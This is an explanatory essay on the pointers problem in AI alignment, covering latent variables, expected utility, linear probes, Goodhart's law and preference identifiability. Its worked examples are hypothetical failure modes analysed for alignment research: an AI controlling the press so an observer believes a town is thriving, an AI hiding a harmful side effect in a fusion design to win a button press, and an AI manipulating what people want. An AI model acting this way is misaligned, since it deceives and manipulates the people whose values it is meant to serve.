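# The pointers problem: specifying human values through a model's latent variables

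## World models, latent variables and concepts in a neural network

The pointers problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Much of what people want is not something they can observe directly. A parent who wants a child at university to be happy, for example, has to infer the child's happiness from phone calls and visits. The problem is to work out what such inferred things correspond to in the world, or inside an AI system that represents the world differently, and how to direct the system at them rather than at people's impressions of them. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gave the usual statement of the problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020).

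### A doctor's world model

A world model is the internal model that a person or an AI uses to predict what they will observe. A doctor's knowledge of disease is a small world model. From a patient's cough and temperature of 39 degrees, the doctor infers an illness that nobody can see directly. *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2020) defines diagnosis as identifying the diseases most likely to be causing the patient's symptoms, given their medical history. Statisticians call the symptoms observed variables. The illness is a latent variable, a quantity in the model that someone has to infer from the observations.

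The inference follows Bayes' rule. With D for the disease and E for the evidence,

P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E).

The probability of the disease after seeing the evidence depends on how common the disease is and on how much more likely that evidence is in patients who have it than in those who don't. Suppose one patient in ten has an invented illness with five symptoms: fever, cough, headache, sore throat and fatigue. Each symptom appears in 80% of ill patients and 10% of the others, and the symptoms occur independently among patients with the same illness status. A fever alone then raises the probability of illness from 10% to 47%. Fever and cough together raise it to 88%, adding a headache raises it to 98%, and all five symptoms still leave it slightly below 100%.

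The five symptoms are correlated. For example, 17% of all patients cough, but 43% of patients with a fever do. Without the illness in the model, the network therefore needs a link between every pair of symptoms, which makes ten links and 31 separate probabilities to estimate. With the illness included, it needs only five links, one from the illness to each symptom, and 11 probabilities. The links between symptoms are unnecessary because, once the doctor knows that a patient is ill, a fever gives no further information about the cough.

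This saving is general. In *Discovering Hidden Variables*, Elidan, Lotner and colleagues show that removing a hidden variable typically leaves all the variables it directly influenced linked to one another. In their example, the network grows from 6 links to 12, and from 17 parameters to 59. They also used a program that looks for dense clusters of links and tests whether adding a hidden variable would explain them better. On the daily price movements of 20 large US technology stocks, the program placed a single hidden variable above Microsoft, Intel, Dell, Cisco and Yahoo. The researchers interpreted this variable as the difference between a strong market and a flat one, which is plausible, but the program did not label it. Many links between individual stocks also remained, so the new variable accounted for only part of the relationship between them.

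Such a variable may or may not stand for something real. The entry *latent variable* in the glossary of IUPAC, the international chemistry body, allows a distinction between a "hidden" variable, which exists beneath the noise, and a "latent" one, which is entirely hypothetical. Most writers use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction matters here because a latent variable can help a model predict well without referring to any one thing in the world.

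Diagnostic models on a realistic scale have existed for decades. *Unsupervised Learning of Noisy-Or Bayesian Networks* (Halpern and Sontag, 2013) uses one called QMR-DT, which links 570 diseases to 4,075 symptoms through 45,470 connections. Each disease that is present has an independent chance of causing each symptom linked to it, and a symptom appears if at least one disease causes it. Experts spent more than 15 person-years building the model by hand, and the original version still lacked an estimated 180 diseases that matter to general internists.

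That gap is in the model's ontology, the set of things and properties that a world model treats as existing. A model with no variable for a patient's disease can't return the right diagnosis, however many symptoms the doctor enters, because it can only spread probability over the diseases it has variables for.

Illness is not the only latent variable, and even things that seem to be in plain view may be latent. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, an essay on Wentworth's work with David Lorell, argues that "ball" is one example. A toddler receives a stream of light and touch, and the toddler's brain infers a ball from it. The general concept of a ball, which combines how balls roll, bounce and fly, is further still from the raw data. On this view, nearly every concept in a working world model is latent. Wentworth and Lorell define a strict class of latent variables, called natural latents,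 which they expect different minds in similar surroundings to share.

### Putting a value on what nobody sees

A world model yields predictions, and predictions alone don't settle what to do. For that, decision theorists add a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good or how preferred it is. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the act makes each outcome:

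EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o), summed over the outcomes o.

(For simplicity this treats the probability of an outcome given an act as an ordinary conditional probability; decision theorists disagree about that in some unusual cases.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying the umbrella guarantees a dry but encumbered walk, worth 5. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If the three outcomes are instead worth 4, 2 and 8, their ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. The encyclopedia notes that the theory predicts many real human choices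 wrongly. It is useful here because it separates what someone believes from what someone wants, which people mix together in ordinary talk.

Nothing in the formula requires the outcomes to be observable. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives an everyday case. His dogs are out of sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, believes they are resting because he can't hear them, and judges that they are reasonably happy. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he evaluates it from his mental model, since he has no current observation of the dogs to evaluate. Hibbard proposed building artificial agents the same way. The agent first learns a model q from its history h of actions and observations. It then computes

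u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z),

where z runs over the possible histories of the model's internal states. The agent considers every hidden story that fits what it has seen, scores each one, and weights the scores by how probable the stories are.

The choice of variable changes what the agent does. The earlier patient, who has a fever, a cough and a headache, is ill with a probability of 98%. One drug suppresses every symptom but does not treat the illness. Another cures nine patients in ten but leaves them coughing for a week. If utility is 1 for a patient free of the illness and 0 otherwise, the first drug has an expected utility of about 0.02 and the second about 0.90. If utility depends on tomorrow's symptoms instead, the first drug has a much higher expected utility. Both calculations can use the same world model and probabilities.

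They do need a model that covers the effects of actions, not just correlations. Richens and his co-authors describe an elderly smoker with chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema is common among such patients and correlates with these symptoms, but it is unlikely to be causing them. Without changing their disease model, the researchers used it to work out which symptoms would go away if a doctor cured a given disease, and diagnostic accuracy on 1,671 written test cases rose from 72.5% to 77.3%.

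### Inside a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable parameters, that predicts text. In pretraining, developers feed it an immense body of text, much of it from the internet, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further, usually on far less data, to behave in particular ways, such as answering questions helpfully. People may write example answers for this stage or rate answers the network has produced. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes large amounts of computing power and data, while some fine-tuning methods take a great deal of human labelling.

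The observed variables for such a network are mostly text. If a medical case report mentions a fever in its first line and the diagnosis in its last, representing something like the illness would help the network predict the last line. No one programs this representation in, so if it exists, the network learned it during training and encodes it somewhere in its activations.

Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. For each token, each layer produces a list of them, often several thousand long. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the list as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. Researchers often call this a "latent space", which is a little confusing, because engineers can read every number in it. But they have to infer what the numbers stand for.

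The leading guess is that concepts correspond to directions in this space. A direction is a fixed set of proportions: so much of the first number, so much of the second, and so on down the list. If "illness" has a direction, then texts that involve illness should produce activations that lie further along it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea as a sum,

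h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ,

where h is the list of activations and each c is the vector for one concept. A French sentence about a hospital would then produce the vector for French plus the vector for hospitals, plus the vectors for everything else the network registers about the sentence. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis.

The simplest tool for finding a direction is a linear probe:

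p = sigmoid(w·h + b).

Here h is the list of activations at one chosen place in the network, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results. The number b shifts the threshold. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the concept is present. With h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, w·h is 2, adding b gives 1, and p is about 0.73. To fit a probe, a researcher collects texts that people have labelled as involving the concept or not, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until p matches the labels as closely as possible. The network's own parameters stay fixed. The fitted w is the candidate direction.

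Probes of this type often succeed. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reports work in which probes could separate concepts related to trustworthiness well before pretraining ended. Some directions also affect behaviour. In a technique called steering, researchers add a multiple of such a vector to the activations while the network runs, and the output changes.

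Even a successful probe is limited evidence that a network represents the intended concept. A network can store many more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction recovered from limited examples may therefore mix in other factors that occurred alongside the intended one. If every text about illness in the sample is also sad, w may reflect sadness as well as illness. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim of linear representation, such as "the network has a direction for illness", has a definite meaning only for a particular model, location inside it, definition of the feature and dataset.

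### Aiming at a measure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that selecting hard on a measure weakens its link to the thing it measured. Suppose a health authority wants healthy patients and counts the diagnosis codes that clinics file, which Halpern and Sontag describe as noisy and biased estimates of what patients actually have. Across a thousand clinics with no incentive to change what they file, fewer codes probably do go with healthier patients. But the ten clinics with the fewest codes will include some with healthy patients and some with clerks who fail to file codes. The more extreme the selection, the more the chosen clinics' low counts tend to overstate their patients' health. Now suppose the authority starts paying clinics for low counts, and some of them stop filing codes. The count falls while the patients stay as ill as before. An AI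 system that searches through thousands of plans for the one that people will rate highest is selecting very hard on people's estimate of what they value.

The obvious remedy, aiming the system at the illness instead of the codes, is difficult because the illness, as the doctor conceives of it, is a variable in the doctor's world model. The AI has learned its own model from different data, and *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) cites arguments that language models can form concepts that don't line up with existing human ontologies. Hibbard saw this difficulty in his own proposal, where the designer has to describe the valued thing before the agent has learned its model, and the description may not match any structure in that model. If people value latent variables of their own models, what should an AI with a different model aim at?

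## The problem: values depend on variables that exist only inside a model

*The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI trying to learn what somebody wants. It shows her pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one of those worlds, a genocide is happening in a small country that rarely makes the news. She would rank that world low if she knew, but nobody can inspect a whole world, and the AI has no reason yet to show her the killing. So she ranks it about level with the peaceful worlds. She gives low ranks to a few other worlds whose pictures include news footage of mass graves. From her answers, the AI may well conclude that she wants genocides to stay out of the news.

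More pictures would help here, but Wentworth's main complaint is that the AI has learned what raises the person's estimate of a world instead of what makes a world better by her standards. These can differ only if her standards apply to something other than her estimates, and it is hard to say what that is.

### Why values need pointers

People value things such as friends, trees and houses, which are latent variables like the toddler's ball. They don't value arrangements of molecules as such, even though the molecules determine whether a friend is well. People had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The inputs to a person's values therefore seem to be fairly high-level latent variables in that person's own world model.

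People also seem to care about the true state of these things, not their own estimate of it. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, and may never learn the answer. In another of Wentworth's examples, a customer pays a company to etch their name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the company leaves the name off, the customer doesn't get what they paid for, even though they will probably never find out. Wentworth came to the idea through the economics of firms, where it is hard to assign blame or design incentives when nobody can tell, even afterwards, what happened.

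The two premises fit together awkwardly, because the variables that a person's values take as inputs exist in the person's head, yet the person wants something outside the head to be the case. This is easy to make sense of for some variables. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise it. Other variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, probably correspond to nothing in the world. The person can't feel the difference, because from the inside all these variables seem to be real things in the world. The problem gets its name because the variables seem like pointers to those things.

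Wentworth concludes that talk of her values "actually being satisfied" is a type error, a programmer's term for giving a function the wrong kind of input. Her utility function takes variables from her model as input, and the world doesn't come divided into those variables. Without a correspondence between the two, there is no definite fact about how well the world satisfies her values, and it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to learn them. He compares this to a program that is supposed to learn to imitate a text-search tool but has no access to text.

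The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another world model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, if any do. Solving it also requires defining "correspond" precisely enough to turn the definition into an objective for an AI. In 2020 Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. His only exception was AI that purely imitates people, which he expected to have mostly unrelated problems.

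### Utility and estimated utility

To show that the problem doesn't come from human muddle, *The Pointers Problem* replaces the person with an idealised agent. The agent's world model is a causal network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, over a set of variables X. The agent has a utility function u(X) and chooses its action A to maximise

E[u(X) | do(A = a)].

The term do(A = a) means that the agent sets A to the value a, rather than observing that A has that value. The agent is also separate from the world it acts on, unlike real people. Most of the variables in X are latent.

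A small example shows what the formula picks out. An observer cares about a distant town. Let H = 1 if the town fares well and H = 0 if it doesn't, with a probability of 0.5 for each, and let her utility simply be H. She never sees H. She reads newspaper reports, which are good with probability 0.9 if the town fares well and 0.2 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a good report raises her estimate to

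P(H = 1 | good) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82,

and a bad one lowers it to about 0.11.

An AI can adopt one of two policies, aid or press control. Aid raises the town's chance of faring well to 0.8. Press control does nothing for the town but makes every report good. The observer doesn't know about either policy, so she interprets the reports as before. Under aid, reports are good with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Her estimate therefore averages 0.76 × 0.82 + 0.24 × 0.11, or about 0.65.

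| Policy | Chance that the town fares well | Chance of a good report | Observer's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Aid | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Press control | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

An AI that maximises her utility chooses aid, while one that maximises her estimate of it chooses press control. The "do" matters because seeing a good report is evidence that the town is faring well, but making the report good does not change the town.

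Press control still comes out ahead if she is generally suspicious of the press. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that somebody controls the press, whatever the state of the town. A good report now raises her estimate only to 0.61, and her average estimate is 0.61 under press control and 0.49 under aid. Press control keeps its lead at any level of suspicion short of certainty, because a good report always raises her estimate at least slightly and press control produces only good reports.

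Wentworth's formula contains an expectation as well, so the agent in his model also acts on an estimate. But it makes that estimate before acting, and it knows which action it is considering. An observer who knew about each policy would put the town's chances at 0.8 under aid and 0.5 under press control, which is correct. Her estimates go wrong when someone else changes how they form and she doesn't know. (Even the well-informed estimate is only as good as her model, so Wentworth wants the AI to aim at u itself.)

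### Ranking actions instead of worlds

One possible fix is for the AI to describe the actions it might take and ask her to rank them, instead of showing her the results and asking how good they look. In the town, this works perfectly as long as she understands what each action does.

Wentworth gives three ways the repair can fail. A person may not have the processing power to work out the consequences of an action. Her world model may be too inaccurate to get them right however long she thinks. Or the action may not fit into her model at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Suppose the AI offers to adjust the software that selects stories for the town's newspapers, and the observer believes newspapers simply print what happens. Her model has no variable for story selection, so she cannot see that the proposal amounts to press control.

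Inaccuracy is hard to define here. A model is usually considered accurate if it predicts observations well, but this one would have to estimate the latent variables well, and nobody has said what a good estimate would be for a variable with no agreed counterpart in the world. Wentworth points out that the genocide example has the same hidden dependence. Saying that the AI optimised her estimate and missed her real utility assumes that her real utility exists.

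A better AI doesn't solve this problem. Jacob Steinhardt argued earlier that a person's value function is a latent variable in the AI's model, so errors in that model could badly distort it. Wentworth replies that the inputs to the value function are latent variables in the person's model, which designers can't choose. An AI that plans with the person's model inherits the person's false predictions, but if it plans with its own model, the variables that the person's values depend on may not be defined there.

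### What choices can't reveal

An AI that inferred people's values from their actions, instead of asking them, would miss some of those values, because people care about many things that their actions hardly affect. One of Wentworth's examples is the happiness of people one will never meet. A person in Leeds can want a stranger in Mumbai to be happy without ever doing anything that affects the stranger, so nothing the person does shows how much they value the stranger's happiness.

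Wentworth argues that people can value things they never think about, because an agent can maximise its utility without calculating all of it. Suppose utility is a sum, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + … + f(Xₙ), with one term for each person in the world, and a decision affects only the third person. The agent only has to compare f(X₃) under each option. Its world model can also calculate only what it needs, just as a program can represent an infinite list in a small amount of memory by storing a rule that generates the entries and running it only for the entries it uses. Likewise, a person's general knowledge about people covers billions of strangers, but the person works out the details of very few. So the AI may have to find a counterpart for variables that the person has never estimated.

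Even when choices involve something a person values, they carry little information. If a donor chooses one of a hundred people to give a dollar to, the AI learns that the donor prefers this to the other 99 options, but not how those 99 compare with each other.

A short derivation from the comments on the post goes further. Divide the variables into observations O, actions A and latent variables L, and define a new utility function by averaging out the latent ones:

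u′(o, a) = E[u(X) | O = o, do(A = a)].

Although u′ depends only on what the agent sees and does, an agent that maximises u′ makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises u, so we cannot tell from an agent's behaviour which of the two it maximises.

The difference matters once an AI starts acting on the observer's behalf. Suppose the observer can pay for the aid herself. Paying raises the town's chances to 0.8, and because she knows she has paid, her estimate also averages 0.8, so both u and u′ recommend paying. Now suppose an AI can also control the press, an action for which her model has no variable. If the AI provides no aid but makes every report good, u′ is 0.82, slightly more than the 0.80 that aid achieves, while u is only 0.5. An AI maximizing u′ would therefore control the press, and one maximizing u would pay for aid, even though both functions fit everything she has ever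 done equally well.

### Do people care about the true state?

Several readers of the post rejected the premise that people value the true state of things. One pointed out that people in rich countries say they value the happiness of distant strangers but give them almost nothing, and concluded that people really value a flattering picture of themselves. Another wanted a friend to be happy rather than just seem happy, but only because a false appearance tends to break down eventually and cause grief. A third observed that people whose senses deceive them can be perfectly content, and inferred that human values apply to their estimates of the world.

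Small donations show that people give strangers little weight, or that they often fail to act on what they value. Neither implies that a false report about the strangers would satisfy them. The contentment of deceived people isn't strong evidence either, since people can only react to what they believe, whatever they value.

The instrumental explanation is the best of the three because it makes a prediction. If the observer minds deception only because she might discover it, she should have no objection to deception that she will never discover. Suppose she could choose between aid and press control, and would then forget the choice. If she wants only pleasant beliefs later on, she should choose press control. Many people would presumably choose aid because the true state matters to them. People may well differ on this, or want both. The premise requires only that some of what people value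 depends on the true state, and it would be surprising if none of it did.

### More than one set of values

Wentworth's agent has a single utility function, which ranks every outcome against every other. Real people often have no settled preference between two outcomes, even after thinking about it. Their preferences may form only a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked.

Wentworth accepts this and argues that it changes little. A partial order is equivalent to a set of complete rankings, where one outcome is better than another only if every ranking in the set agrees. Say the observer cares about the town's welfare H and its political freedom F, both latent, and can't settle how to trade them off. Her preferences are then a family of utility functions, wH + (1 − w)F, one for each weight w that she considers reasonable. Every function in the family takes H and F as inputs, so the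 AI still has to find out what H and F correspond to, and it also has to handle her indecision about w.

A commenter raised a more serious version of the objection. People have to infer someone else's values from that person's behaviour, and the result depends on how they choose to describe the behaviour. There may be no uniquely correct description, just as there is no uniquely correct fraction for approximating pi. 22/7 is easier to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, so the better choice depends on the use. On this view, an AI can only model people in some reasonable way and satisfy the values in that model.

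In reply, Wentworth imagined a robot with a utility function written into its code. An engineer could describe the robot as atoms, as a circuit or as a program, and might ascribe different goals to it at each level. "The utility function in the code" would still have a clear referent. The example shows that a phrase can have one definite referent even when the system can be described in many ways. But this referent exists because a programmer wrote it, and nobody wrote a utility function into human beings. The reply leaves open whether "human values" refers to one thing. If it doesn't, an AI needs a way to choose among the candidates as well as a pointer.

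### An old problem, and whose beliefs to use

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, wrote in a review of *The Pointers Problem* that its question was important but "not that novel". She considered it very similar to Peter de Blanc's earlier problem of an agent whose ontology changes, and wasn't persuaded that causal networks improved on his treatment. Another reader thought the pointers problem was mostly the philosophers' question of how symbols get their meaning, applied to values. Wentworth took the name from posts by the alignment researcher Abram Demski.

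The charge is largely fair, but it doesn't make the problem less serious. The post adds a demonstration that the problem arises even for a textbook agent with consistent preferences and no biases, so correcting people's reasoning errors would not remove it. Demski welcomed the post for putting two facts in direct conflict: people value variables in their models, and they value actual states of the world. In his follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, he added that an approximate answer is rarely good enough because of Goodhart's law.

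Demski disagreed with Wentworth about the remedy. Wentworth was looking for a general way to match one model's variables to another's, so that the AI could plan with its own, better model. Demski replied that the person has no reason to want this, because they would judge the best plan to be the one that scores highest under their own beliefs. If the AI believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the AI will make plans that the person doesn't trust, even with a perfect copy of their utility function. So the AI should also adopt the person's prior, the beliefs they hold before seeing the evidence. If the AI's model deserves the person's trust, an AI that starts from that prior should come to trust the model too.

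When Demski discussed an AI that reasons from human beliefs, an idea many people recoil from, he meant the prior people would endorse on reflection, not the beliefs they happen to hold. That prior includes how they would want to revise their concepts when these turn out to be wrong. Wentworth agreed that a fully satisfactory solution needs something like this, but still expected a general matching method to work for most concepts. He wanted the method to report an error when a variable has no counterpart, rather than return a wrong match.

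Kosoy worked out how an agent could start from a prior and still value latent variables. In her model, the agent keeps one fixed, rough description of the world and assigns utility to the states in that description. For the observer, these might be "the town fares well" and "the town doesn't". The prior contains many detailed hypotheses about how the world works, each with its own set of states S and a map ι from those states to the rough ones. If r is the utility of a rough state, the utility of a detailed state s is r(ι(s)). The newspapers might be honest under one hypothesis and edited by a ministry under another, but both hypotheses specify which of their detailed states count as the town faring well. The observer can then find out that the press is corrupt without losing track of what she values.

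Kosoy asks how the AI can do better than the person if both have the same prior and utility function and the person already acts nearly optimally on them. She answers that the AI has other ways to observe and act, including access to a programmable computer, which lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

Her model makes the problem clearer, but I think it also moves the hard part into the maps ι, which match rough states to detailed ones and which the agent has from the start. A person who has never heard of neural networks or quantum fields presumably has no rule for which states of those networks or fields amount to a friend being happy. Someone still has to say how to extend the person's concepts to hypotheses the person has never considered.

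### A concept in the AI's model is not yet a pointer

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked why ordinary language doesn't solve the problem. An advanced AI will probably understand English very well, so a person could find the matching variable in its model by describing the concept in a sentence. Adam Shimi doubted that the sentence would pick out the same concept. A person's idea of a fusion power generator may include safety precautions, while an AI's may include only what makes fusion efficient. Physicists have also kept using words such as "gravity" after new theories changed their meanings.

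"The AI understands what I mean" could mean two things, according to a further comment. The AI's concept and the person's could pick out the same things in the world, or the AI could just be very good at predicting how the person will react to words. An AI could predict everything the observer will ever say about the town by tracking the newspaper reports, without representing how the town is doing. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that the concepts match, at least in situations where the reports still reflect reality.

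Wentworth was willing to grant Ngo that the right concept exists in the AI's model, but replied that this is necessary for a pointer, not sufficient. The designers also need to know which variable it is, or have some other way of referring to it, before they can build a training signal around it. Suppose they train an AI to maximise how often a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button, because the training signal refers to the button and not to what the person had in mind.

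Ngo thought this treated two problems as one, finding the variable and getting the AI to care about it. He suggested calling the second the motivation problem. He also pointed out that what counts as a good enough pointer seems to depend on the AI. A precise sentence would be enough for an alien that obeys every command it understands. For an alien that learns from reward, the pointer would be a set of labelled examples, and for one whose values only surgery can change, it would be a particular group of neurons.

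Wentworth answered that each of these cases requires someone to specify the intended thing and nothing else. The sentence has to cover everything the speaker cares about that the alien wouldn't guess. The examples have to reward the intended thing in every respect that matters, and the surgeon has to find the neurons that actually carry the concept. He therefore limited the pointers problem to specification. Solving it means specifying what people want well enough that an AI that reliably followed specifications would do it.

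## How the problem differs from inferring, improving and protecting human preferences

Some people who discuss the pointers problem mean something other than Wentworth's question about specification. Demski's January 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* separates five problems that people were discussing under that name. Behaviour may not reveal what somebody values (identifiability). People may be unable to evaluate a plan properly even by their own standards, so an AI needs some account of a better evaluation (amplification). Nobody can write out everything people value, so designers need a short instruction from which an AI will learn the rest (the compressed pointer). An AI that aims at what people want may gain by changing what they want (manipulation). Finally, the AI's model may have no variable for the thing people value, as when it represents many interacting symptoms but not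 depression itself (ontology mismatch).

Demski read Wentworth as mainly describing ontology mismatch, with some amplification. The list of five problems assumes an AI that learns human values, though Demski didn't claim this was the only way to build a safe AI. The problems contribute to each other, but each can also occur alone.

### Chocolate, vanilla and three explanations

A customer at an ice-cream counter chooses chocolate over vanilla. An AI watching her has the same concepts of chocolate and vanilla as she does, so it knows what her preferences would be about, but it still can't tell which flavour she prefers. She may like chocolate and choose what she likes. She may hate chocolate and be "anti-rational", always choosing what she likes least. Or she may not care about flavours and order chocolate out of habit. An AI that has to buy her a dessert should get chocolate in the first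 case, vanilla in the second, and either in the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a pair, (p, R). The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what the person does in every situation, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and habits. A pair fits the person if

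p(R) = π.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for chocolate | Reward for vanilla | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate-lover | Takes the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Chocolate |
| Anti-rational chocolate-hater | Takes the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Chocolate |
| Creature of habit | Ignores rewards, orders chocolate | 0 | 0 | Chocolate |

Observing more of a person's behavior doesn't help identify their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Every possible R still fits π, because there is always a planner that returns π whatever R is.

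Regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward that the AI's choice brings, measures the possible damage. Suppose one flavour is worth 1 to the customer, the other is worth −1, and the AI doesn't know which is which. If it always buys chocolate, its regret could be 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever flavour the customer prefers, and no other method has a lower worst case. A theorem from earlier work gives the same bound in general, showing that whatever the AI does, some reward function leaves it with at least half of the largest possible regret.

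### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The anti-rational customer is absurd, and scientists often deal with absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a thing. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only one more step, applying p to R, to produce the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code can turn the policy into a bad pair. For the creature of habit, those lines define a planner that ignores the reward and follows π. They can instead define a reward of 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. These bad pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.

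The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex, because it also has to separate mistakes from preferences. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Describing the creature of habit requires no such detail, because nothing she does counts as a mistake.

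This last step is a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest one. If human behaviour comes from values and a flawed planner, the shortest program for π may contain both, and bad pairs built from π would then be slightly longer. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could put the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leave the laws empty, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. This objection is a good one, but it works only if the shortest program for human behaviour divides neatly into a planner and a reward function, and there is little reason to expect that of a brain.

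The objection also does little to rule out the chocolate-hater. Reversing the signs of both p and R adds almost nothing to the program, so a person's values and their exact opposite are about equally simple. A rule that always picked the shortest program would choose between them based on a few characters, and the result could depend on the programming language. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah raised a further caveat when he introduced Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a plainer version of the argument. He thought the proof was suggestive, but cautioned that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the other ways machine-learning systems favour simple solutions.

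### What people assume about one another

People routinely infer each other's preferences, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suggested that these assumptions might come from people reusing their models of themselves to understand others. For example, someone who values her own happiness would find it unnatural to think that her neighbour values unhappiness and is also bad at getting it.

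One reader of Armstrong's post thought a few obvious assumptions would be enough. That morning he had used a knife to make a sandwich rather than stab himself, which is evidence that he didn't want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that ruling out one wrong reward function is easy, but a great many remain, and giving enough examples to exclude them all would amount to specifying the right one by hand. The reader wanted only to make harmful reward functions rarer, but that may not be enough for an AI that optimises hard for whichever one it settles on.

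A comment on *reward learning summary* proposes a more formal assumption, a prior that favours planners that would earn a high average reward on randomly chosen goals. This prior counts heavily against the anti-rational planner but not against a perfectly rational person whose only goal is to do exactly what π prescribes, so it must be combined with another assumption.

Recent work on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour, shows how much a good assumption can achieve. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a trivial solution. If a person takes action a in situation s with probability π(a|s), the reward function

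r(s, a) = log π(a|s)

fits their behaviour perfectly. On this reading, a customer who walks down Mill Street to an ice-cream shop every day just enjoys walking down Mill Street. If the shop moves, someone who wants ice cream will follow it and someone who likes Mill Street won't. The review cites a 2021 proof that observing someone in two environments, where actions have sufficiently different consequences, determines the rewards up to a constant. But this kind of proof assumes a form for the planner. An anti-rational ice-cream hater would follow the shop too, and only the assumption excludes her.

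The assumption also has to be roughly true. Economists often assume that each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. People seem to discount hyperbolically instead. For example, someone may prefer £100 today to £110 tomorrow, but £110 in 31 days to £100 in 30. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that the behaviour of people who discount like this doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy for them. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour may depart from a standard model of the planner before the inferred rewards are wrong. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether a user's biases can be identified from behaviour, and contrasts passive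 observation with intervention.

The mechanism that produces the behaviour is another source of evidence. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand that probably beats Bob's, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls, either because she judged from the cards that she would win and wants the money, or because she judged from Bob's manner that she would lose and wants to flatter him. Inspecting her algorithm would tell us which explanation is right, provided we knew which part of it represents her chance of winning. If Alice is human, finding that part means working out what patterns in her brain refer to, which is close to the pointers problem.

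Some values never show in behaviour. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that an AI could infer these from a person's other values, because human values have a rational structure. An AI that knows a parent values a child's health could infer that the parent wants clean water in the town where the child is about to live. Even if the AI inferred all of the parent's values correctly, it would have a description of them only in the parent's terms, so the pointers problem would remain unsolved.

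### Judging a plan nobody can read

Suppose the AI knows exactly what the observer of the distant town values and represents the town as she does. It offers her two plans for the town, each ten thousand pages long. One is better by her standards, but she can't take in enough of either to tell which. A perfect simulation of her would have the same limits, so it wouldn't help. Goodhart's law implies that the plan she rates highest will tend to look good in the parts she reads.

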